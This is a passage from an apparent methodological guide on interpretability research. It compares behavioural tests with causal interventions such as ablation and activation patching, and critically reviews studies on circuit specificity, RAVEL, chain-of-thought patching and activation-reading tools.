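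For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored the model's units and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit contains the units kept for at least half of its prompts. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. They did this first with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units (component circuits) and then with individual MLP neurons. They also used two scoring methods, attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP), which estimates the effect of a patch with a modified gradient.

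Let Δ(A, B) be the fall in accuracy on task A after ablating the circuit of task B. For T tasks, the specificity gap of task A is

gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − (1/(T − 1)) · Σ Δ(A, B), summed over all tasks B other than A

This differs slightly from the gap in the worked example. Li and Subramani compare the effects of different circuits on the same test, which removes the problem of unequal baselines, while the worked example compares the effects of one circuit on different tests. The two gaps can differ for a single task. If one circuit lowers every score by 40 points and the others lower every score by 5, the first circuit's gap on its own task is 35 by Li and Subramani's method and 0 by the worked example's. Averaged over all the tasks, however, both gaps equal the mean effect of circuits on their own tasks minus their mean effect on other tasks.

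| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse: share of one prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median, %) | 88.6 | 78.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Necessity: extra accuracy lost compared with a random set, as a share of intact accuracy | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
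| Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

The component circuits found with EAP-IG have a small specificity gap, meaning that ablating another task's circuit reduces accuracy on a task nearly as much as ablating the task's own. The circuits are nonetheless consistent from prompt to prompt, and ablating them reduces accuracy far more than ablating a random set of components of the same size and composition. A researcher who had studied only addition would therefore have found a stable and necessary "addition circuit" without learning that it was hardly specific to addition.

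The gap for RelP component circuits averaged 5.4 points, but it was 13.1 and 13.7 points in the two Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other three.

Neuron circuits are much more specific, but they contain only about 4% of the neurons that matter for any one prompt. On the task with two names, ablating the neuron circuit didn't change accuracy. Li and Subramani found a possible reason in an additional experiment on Gemma 2 2B, using features from sparse autoencoders, which had about the same specificity gap as neurons. Ablating the 256 features shared by most prompts left accuracy on the two-name task at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features made the right name far less probable. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

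Overlap explains most of the difference between components and neurons. With EAP-IG, the component circuits for two different tasks shared on average 56% of their combined components. Neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except those for the two sets of science questions. The scoring method mattered even more than the task, since EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the *same* task shared only 23% of their combined components and 16% of their neurons.

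To see whether the rest of a component circuit was more specific, Li and Subramani used stricter circuits, containing only components selected for every prompt, and ablated the shared and unshared parts separately. For every task except addition, ablating the shared part did the most damage. Ablating the components found in only one task's circuit mostly harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was the exception, since ablating the components found only in its circuit caused a loss of 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

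These circuits are very large, which limits what can be concluded from the result. On addition, the top 10% of components included an average of about 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. Setting nearly every MLP block to zero is bound to ruin performance on any task. The near-zero gap is strong evidence against automatically extracted circuits of this size, but much weaker evidence against a circuit of a few attention heads that have been analysed individually.

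The scoring adds to the problem, because any output other than the right token counts as an error. An ablation that only made the model answer in the wrong format would look like a loss of the ability to do the task. Floor effects also limit some of the results. Gemma 2 2B scored only 51% on Boolean logic, which is about chance because each problem has two possible answers. None of the tasks required several steps or a long answer. In larger models, the mechanisms for different tasks might overlap less.

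### Asking for one change and no other

So far, an intervention has counted as specific if it lowered some scores but not others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is stricter and requires the intervention to produce a particular new answer. Its dataset contains thousands of entities with several known attributes each, such as a city's country, continent, language and time zone.

To test whether a feature holds the continent, the experimenter runs the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the feature with its value from "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". With the same replacement, "People in Paris speak" should still lead to "French". The benchmark has one score for each requirement and averages them:

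- Cause is the share of swaps after which the model gives the donor's value for the target attribute.
- Iso (for isolation) is the share of swaps after which the model's answer about another attribute stays the same. It is averaged over the other attributes.
- Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Some extreme cases help with reading these scores. They assume that the two cities differ in every attribute.

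| Intervention | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Replaces everything about Paris with Tokyo | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reduces the output to nonsense | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replaces only the continent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A Disentangle score of 0.5 is therefore not a good result, and a report should always give Cause and Iso separately. An intervention that causes general damage scores zero on both, even though the damage can look like a strong effect in an ablation study.

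The same design works for the negation heads. The base sentence could be "I did not love the food" and the donor "I did really love the soup". After the patch, the model should label the review as positive but still output "food" when asked what the review is about. If it outputs "soup", the heads carry more than negation.

Huang and colleagues also extended distributed alignment search to look for directions that satisfy both requirements at once. In Llama2-7B, this version outperformed all the other methods they compared. RAVEL holds back some cities for one test and some prompt templates for another.

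Perfect isolation may be impossible. If a model derives the continent from the country, an intervention that changes Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia. A low Iso score would then reflect how the model organises its knowledge, and it would be a mistake to require the two attributes to be separate.

### When the target score goes up

Interventions can also raise a score for the wrong reason. Some researchers have tried to improve multilingual reasoning by weakening the part of a model's activations that varies with language. In *What Language-Subspace Interventions Capture, Remove, and Improve*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 versions of this idea on Qwen2.5-7B, using 250 school mathematics problems in eleven languages. They checked whether each answer was correct and whether it was in the language of the problem.

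| Version | Correct (%) | In the right language (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| Highest accuracy | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
| Highest joint score | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

The intervention in the second row raised accuracy by almost three points, but correct answers in the wrong language made up about 12 points of that model's accuracy. The joint score, which counts only correct answers in the requested language, therefore fell by 8.8 points. The version with the best joint score removed a single direction and raised the score by 1.60 points. This was the best of 37 results on the same problems, so part of the gain may be due to luck.

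The team then tried to get the same accuracy gain without editing the activations. They left each problem in its own language but changed the worked examples and the answer cue to English or Chinese. In Qwen2.5, accuracy rose by 1.78 points with English and 3.42 with Chinese, while the share of answers in the right language fell by 65 and 95 points. The gain from editing activations may therefore come from shifting the model towards languages in which it calculates better. The comparison doesn't prove this, but it removes the reason for crediting the gain to a cleaner reasoning process.

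Changing the prompt in this way is an easy control to run for any intervention that improves a score. The off-target tests should also cover the task's unstated conditions, such as the language, format and length of the answer.

### Capabilities that nobody thought to test

A checklist contains only the capabilities its authors thought of. In the worked example, A would have looked like a pure negation circuit without the antonym test, and it could also affect a dozen capabilities that were not tested. The 31-point gap therefore means only that A is specific compared with three particular capabilities, which the write-up should name.

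Research on a mechanism can suggest new behavioural tests. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how language models, mainly CodeLlama-13B, track objects that are put into boxes, moved and removed. They found that the model handles "Remove the jar from Box 2" by attaching a tag to the jar that suppresses it whichever box the question is about. Such a tag should cause errors when, for example, another box also contains a jar. The researchers predicted several kinds of failure from the mechanism, confirmed them with behavioural tests, and noted that existing tests had missed them. Cancelling the tag partly fixed the problem.

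This approach finds failures that follow from a mechanism somebody already understands. To find unexpected damage, the experimenter can run the intact and ablated models on a large sample of ordinary text and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. The passages with the largest changes may point to a capability missing from the checklist, and the experimenter can then write new items to test it. A small average change is weaker evidence that the ablation caused no other damage, because a rare capability may hardly affect the average even if the ablation has destroyed it.

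### Shared components

Li and Subramani themselves raise a more fundamental objection, that low specificity may be how models really work. Using one way of retrieving a word from the prompt for many tasks would be efficient, and could help a model with new tasks. They cite Merullo and colleagues, who found that 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for the two-names task also took part in a task about coloured objects. A component shared by both tasks would have a low specificity gap and still be part of a real mechanism.

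The objection is right about mechanisms, but if the heads serve both negation and antonyms, the original claim that "these heads compute negation" is still misleading. The experimenter should restate the claim in terms of the shared operation, for instance "these heads reverse an evaluation". If this new claim is right, ablation should also harm performance on sentences like "The chef failed to impress us" but not affect verb agreement. The experimenter should test this on sentences that they didn't use to formulate the claim, because the claim will automatically fit the ones they did use.

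If intervening on a set of components harms performance on every task on the list, this method gives no reason to attribute a particular operation to them. The components may do something all text requires, such as preparing tokens for later layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six of Li and Subramani's circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, whose function is still unknown. The other three were attention heads that seemed to have general roles, including one that mostly attended to the start-of-text marker.

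Tasks can also share a component without sharing any operation, because the directions of different features can overlap. If two features have directions given by unit vectors f and g, pushing the activation by δ along f changes its value along g by δ(f · g). For example, if f is the negation direction and f · g = 0.3, a push of 10 along f changes the value along g by 3.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, reduced this spill-over by making the directions closer to right angles. They retrained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on overlap, inserted it into Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the model around it. They then swapped features representing first names and checked whether the new name appeared and whether the model still solved the mathematics problem. In one case "Mike" became "Aquaman", and the model still correctly worked out that he writes 624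 pages a year. Stronger penalties made the interventions more isolated without a significant loss of accuracy on standard problems. But they achieved this by changing the model. In an unmodified model, the same off-target damage could come from overlapping features or from a shared operation, and the tests in a checklist can't always distinguish the two.

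## What to conclude when the two kinds of test disagree

Suppose the restaurant-review model labels every negated review correctly, yet ablating the supposed negation heads changes nothing. The two results are compatible. The behavioural tests show that the model handles negation in those reviews, and the ablation shows that it can do so without those heads. The results conflict only if someone treats both as settling a third claim, such as "these heads compute negation".

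Results that agree can also mislead, so the table covers all four combinations of results. An intervention "has an effect" if it changes the answers more than matched controls do. If the model fails the behavioural tests, an effect means that a patch makes the model give the right answer.

| Behavioural tests | Intervention on the heads | Rival explanations | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Effect | The heads carry negation; they carry something that varies with it; any damage there changes the answer | Swap in donors that separate negation from the verb and from the final answer, then test other capabilities |
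| Pass | No effect | Other components do the work; a backup takes over; the work is spread out; the intervention failed | Patch a site that must matter, then ablate or patch several components together |
| Fail | Effect | The model has the information but doesn't use it; the patch supplies the answer; the patch changes how the model responds; one of many patches got lucky | Fix the site in advance, use donors with a different answer, and restrict the form of the output |
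| Fail | No effect | The model lacks the capability; the prompt doesn't bring it out; neither test is sensitive enough | Change the wording and answer format until the model passes, then repeat the intervention |

Researchers are most likely to stop too early when the model passes the behavioural test and the intervention works. A single successful patch meets only the first of four conditions that the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets for strong evidence of a circuit: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples.

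If the model passes the behavioural test but the intervention has no effect, the experimenter should first try the same method on the residual stream at the word "not". If the answer still doesn't change, the fault is probably in the code or the choice of inputs. If it does change, the heads may still matter, because self-repair can hide the loss of a component. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) acknowledges that patching one layer at a time can't distinguish processing spread over many layers from local processing that the patch missed. Telling them apart would require patches across several consecutive layers, edits along particular directions and resampling ablations.

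When a model fails the behavioural test and the intervention has no effect, the experimenter learns very little. Ablation can't remove a behaviour that isn't there, and patching needs a clean run that produces the right answer. The next step is therefore to change the behavioural test. Changing one field in the answer form was enough to make Opus 5 reject every flawed mechanics problem. An experimenter who had looked for the mechanism under the original form would often have been studying runs in which the model never used it.

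### A failure that a patch repairs

When a model fails a behavioural test but a causal intervention has an effect, it is easy to over-read the result as evidence of hidden knowledge. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, studied school mathematics problems that a model can usually solve only if it writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought). LLaMA 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of them with written reasoning but 8.7% when told to give only the answer.

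The team saved the activations at every token of the written reasoning, then patched them one at a time into the last position of the answer-only prompt and let the model continue. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer, even when the original reasoning had ended in a wrong one.

That figure is the best result of many attempts per problem, one for each token at about half the layers. If each patch had an independent 1% chance of succeeding by luck, 500 patches would produce at least one success 99.3% of the time. The average success rate, which is more informative, ranged from 18.2% to 32.7% across layers in LLaMA, well above the 8.7% without a patch.

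Disturbance doesn't explain most of these successes. When the team replaced the activations behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% of the patches still worked. But a patch can also succeed by making the model ignore the instruction to give only the answer. Patches from verbs and names often made the model start writing out its reasoning again, while patches from numbers tended to produce a short answer that was usually wrong. Patches from early in the reasoning recovered many answers if the model was allowed to write enough text.

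This suggests that many patches restart the reasoning rather than supply a finished answer. An experimenter could test this by restricting the model's output to a number. If the success rate falls sharply, the patched state mostly holds the beginnings of a solution, or just a tendency to work step by step. The follow-up *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) labels each saved state by whether it recovers the right answer. An experimenter could use such labels to choose one layer and position on half the problems, then test that choice on the rest, which would remove the problem of many attempts.

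### Both tests on the same reasoning steps

Most studies run the two kinds of test on different items, so a difference in scores could come from the items. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran both on the same items. They asked whether a model's answer depends on the intermediate steps it writes down, or whether the model reaches the answer another way and the steps only accompany it.

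Each prompt lists facts about invented names, in the form "The r of X is Y". The model has to follow a chain of two to six facts, write the name it reaches at each step, and give the last name as its answer. For every step, the researchers built a second prompt with one fact changed so that the step leads to a different name. The facts in the original prompt lead from this new name to a different final answer, so the researchers know in advance what the model should answer if it uses the step.

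They then changed the step in two ways:

- In the text edit, they replaced the name in the model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there.
- In the patch, they left the text alone and replaced the activations at the name's tokens with those from the run on the second prompt.

Either test succeeds only if the model gives the predicted new answer. This flip-to-target criterion is stricter than requiring only that the answer change, because general damage to the model would rarely produce one particular invented name.

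In Qwen3-4B, the text edit succeeded in 88.2% of cases and the patch, at layer 8 of 36, in 76.9%. The same activations inserted at a random position succeeded in 11.3%. On matched cases the gap was 11.4 points. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

| | Patch gives the predicted answer | Patch doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Text edit gives the predicted answer | 640 | 111 |
| Text edit doesn't | 14 | 86 |

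The two tests agree in about 85% of cases. In nearly all the others, text editing gives the higher estimate of how far the answer depends on the stated steps. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates this dependence and that evaluators should treat its scores as upper bounds.

The gap is real, but that explanation of it is less secure. As a positive control, the researchers patched the underlying fact in the prompt and let the model write all its reasoning again. This succeeded in only 83% of cases, and they treat that rate as the most a patch could achieve. Text editing beat even that ceiling by about 5 points, so nearly half the gap may reflect the limits of patching. (They put the step patch at 96% of the ceiling, but the reported rates give 93%.)

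A patch at layer 8 also leaves the old name in the layers below it, where later tokens can still attend to it. When the two names have different numbers of tokens, the patch covers only part of the name. The text edit has neither problem. Patching every layer at the name's tokens in the 111 disputed cases would show how much of the gap comes from an incomplete patch.

A text edit directly changes the written step, so it is arguably the better test of whether the answer depends on that step. The researchers worry that the model may simply re-read a transcript that the edit has made inconsistent, but a model would also use a step it had written itself by reading the transcript. The patch tests the narrower question of whether activations at the step, from a given layer on, carry the name into the answer.

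The gap was largest on the easiest items, at 20.2 points for two steps, and fell to 6.6 points for six. The patch's success rate stayed between 75% and 79% throughout, so the gap narrowed because text edits worked less often on long chains. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the patch's success rate fell from 68.4% at two steps to 29.7% at six, and the text edit's stayed 9 to 19 points higher. Only 120 of that model's 250 runs gave a correct answer in the right format, and the researchers excluded the rest. The study tested two small models from one family on a single artificial task, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other models or to ordinary reasoning.

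### Tools that read activations

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme published *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), with a result that appears to count against internal evidence. The paper introduced CHIVE, an automated procedure for finding out why a model did something unexpected. A language model reads 30 responses to each of many prompts, most of them from real conversations, and picks out odd behaviour. An investigator, also a language model, then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

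In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program. The function `randomNum(max, min)` returns values from 2 to 11 when called with 10 and 2, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused most of the errors.

These experiments supply claims known to be true or false. Each claim is that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The team counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded edits in between. The false claims are plausible, because the investigator had thought each one worth testing.

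A separate model then predicted which claims were true. In one condition it saw only the transcript. In the others it could also use one of three tools on Gemma's activations: an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), a natural-language autoencoder (which writes a description of an activation) or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. The scores below are AUROCs, which measure how well the predictor ranked true claims above false ones (0.5 is chance).

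| Evidence available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool led to more accurate predictions than the transcript, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly less accurate. The tools did affect the predictions, though. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, because the autoencoder's descriptions made it more likely to predict that an edit would make no difference. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they included an explicit causal link between the two for only 3 of 479 true claims.

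All three tools only read Gemma's activations, so the result compares two kinds of observation and does not show that behavioural tests beat interventions. The team ruled out patching and steering because the answer to each claim is the result of an experiment, and a predictor that could intervene might come close to running that experiment. The result fits Eftekharizadeh's finding that information can be easy to read from activations without having much influence.

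The target was also behavioural, because Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about how the model's behaviour would change, not about its internal computation. The investigator proposed every edit after reading transcripts, which probably favours predictors that also read transcripts. If the cause of a behaviour isn't visible in the text, the investigator is unlikely to have thought of an edit that tests it.

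Still, Anthropic uses tools like these when it assesses its own models, often on questions that editing the prompt can't settle, such as whether a model suspected that it was being tested. In their accompanying post, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive, and ideally checking them by changing the prompt or the activations. That seems right, because there is little reason to trust a tool's output when we can't check it if the tool adds nothing in cases where we can.

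Interventions have helped to predict how models behave on unfamiliar inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used variables that earlier intervention studies had located in a model to try to predict whether its answers to such inputs would be correct. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds, and the unfamiliar version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign.

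For each new prompt, the researchers inserted the activation that holds the variable into several prompts that the model was known to answer correctly. If the model then gave the same answer as on the new prompt, that answer had probably come through the familiar mechanism, and they predicted that it was correct. Across five tasks, this improved the average AUROC on unfamiliar inputs by 13.84% over earlier methods, which used the model's confidence or ordinary probes. However, someone first had to find the mechanism for each task, and nobody has done this for CHIVE's behaviours, which came from ordinary conversations.

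### An early attempt at a combined score

*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) tries to turn interventions into a score that can be used alongside accuracy. Its framework, CALM, borrows the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics. A model counts as competent at a task if its answers depend on the properties that determine the right answer and on no others.

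One study tested BERT and RoBERTa on 14 tasks about word meaning. In one task, the model fills the gap in "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light". The right answer, "device", is the category that lasers belong to. Other tasks concern parts, uses or locations. For each of the 14 relations, the researchers trained a probe to detect it in the activations, then slightly changed the activation at the gap so that the probe no longer detected it. On the laser task, removing the category relation should change all the model's predictions, while removing any of the other 13 should change none.

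If a is the share of predictions that change in the first case and r the average share that stay the same in the others, the competence score is

C = (a + 13r) / 14

BERT and RoBERTa had nearly equal accuracy, at 30.99% and 30.94%, but BERT scored higher on competence, at 0.381 to RoBERTa's 0.334, and was ahead on 12 of the 14 tasks. The larger a model's lead in competence on a task, the better its accuracy tended to be relative to the other model's, with a rank correlation of 0.508. With only 14 tasks, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time (p = 0.064), so this is weak evidence that competence tracks accuracy.

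The score is flawed because it mostly rewards resistance to interventions, and the comparison with a random baseline hides this. Davies and colleagues point out that both models scored much higher than 1/14 (0.071), the score of a model whose predictions always change. But a model could score 13/14 (0.929) without using the right relation if its predictions never changed.

BERT's score of 0.381 also implies considerable off-target damage. Since a lies between 0 and 1, r must have been between 0.33 and 0.41, so removing a supposedly irrelevant relation changed about 60% or more of BERT's predictions. Either BERT relied heavily on the wrong relations, as the framework assumes, or the edits damaged more than their targets. Reporting a and r separately, along with the effect of random edits of the same size, would help distinguish these explanations. The specificity gap now partly serves this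 purpose, and it doesn't reward a model whose predictions never change.

### Does a stable circuit predict generalisation?

A model that applies one method to every input should handle new inputs better than one that switches between methods. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, bases a measure called circuit stability on this idea. For each type of problem within a task, Sun estimates how much ablating each edge changes the model's performance, and ranks the edges by importance. Circuit stability is the average rank correlation between the rankings for different types of problem.

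Sun compared Gemma 2 2B's circuits for 64 types of addition problem, with one to eight digits in each number. The circuits fell into about five groups, and those for problems with the longer number first were in a different group from those for problems with the longer number second. The model also got 70% of problems right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, but 47% when the two-digit number came first. A model that added numbers the same way in either order would show neither difference.

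A second case shows that a model's circuits should sometimes differ between inputs. Parentheses make no difference to a logical expression that contains only "not", "True" and "False". Yet phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, used different circuits with and without them, and adding them lowered its accuracy by 40%. When the expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the answer, so different circuits are appropriate. The model did use different circuits for those expressions, and its accuracy held up much better. To judge whether a difference between circuits is a warning sign, researchers therefore have to know beforehand whether the task requires the inputs to be treated differently.

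Both cases are correlations within a single model. In a third case, asking Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to reason step by step raised both circuit stability and accuracy on questions about sport, but the instruction could have raised each independently of the other. Sun also split those questions at random, so stability there measures how much the circuit varies between samples of the same task, not between types of problem.

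Makou and colleagues found that circuits can also differ just because they come from different samples of the same task, so anyone who uses stability as a predictor needs a baseline for this variation. A convincing test would measure stability on short problems in many models, use it to predict which models will do well on longer problems, and check whether the prediction beats one based on short-problem accuracy alone. Until someone does this, stability is better used for choosing new inputs to test than as a substitute for testing them.

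### Which evidence to prefer, and what it costs

The choice depends on the question, and for several common questions behaviour is the more direct evidence.

| Question | Better evidence | Access needed | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often will the model misread reviews like ours? | Behaviour | Inputs and outputs | Labelling a random sample |
| Does the answer depend on this word? | Behaviour, with edited prompts | Inputs and outputs | Writing clean edits and sampling repeatedly |
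| Does the answer depend on this written step? | Behaviour, with edited reasoning | The ability to continue from altered text | Working out what the new answer should be |
| Will the model cope with a new kind of review? | Behaviour on that kind | Inputs and outputs | Finding or writing examples |
| Do these heads carry negation? | Intervention | Activations | Matched inputs, controls and an explicit algorithm |
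| Does a failing model hold information it doesn't use? | Intervention, then a changed prompt | Activations | Fixing the site in advance and ruling out a change in how the model responds |
| What else is lost if we disable these heads? | Both together | Activations | A checklist run before and after |

Access to the model often determines which tests researchers can run. Patching requires the weights or a provider that exposes activations. Some behavioural tests also need more than ordinary access, because a commercial service may not let users edit a model's reasoning and have the model continue from the edited version.

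Computing is seldom the largest expense. A CHIVE investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating models, excluding the cost of running the model under study. The researchers spent most of their own effort teaching the screening model what counts as interesting behaviour. Davies and colleagues needed less than 20 hours on one old graphics card for all their main experiments. Approximate methods can estimate the importance of every edge in a circuit from a small, fixed number of passes through the model. An exhaustive search, such as He and colleagues' test of every pair of heads, takes much more computing.

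Researchers' time is harder to save. To run a causal intervention, they have to build input pairs that differ in one variable, choose controls and work out what each component does, and much of that work has to be repeated for each new model. A behavioural checklist also needs careful writing, but the same sentences can be used to test any number of models. This is another reason to try a behavioural test first when the rival explanations predict different answers.
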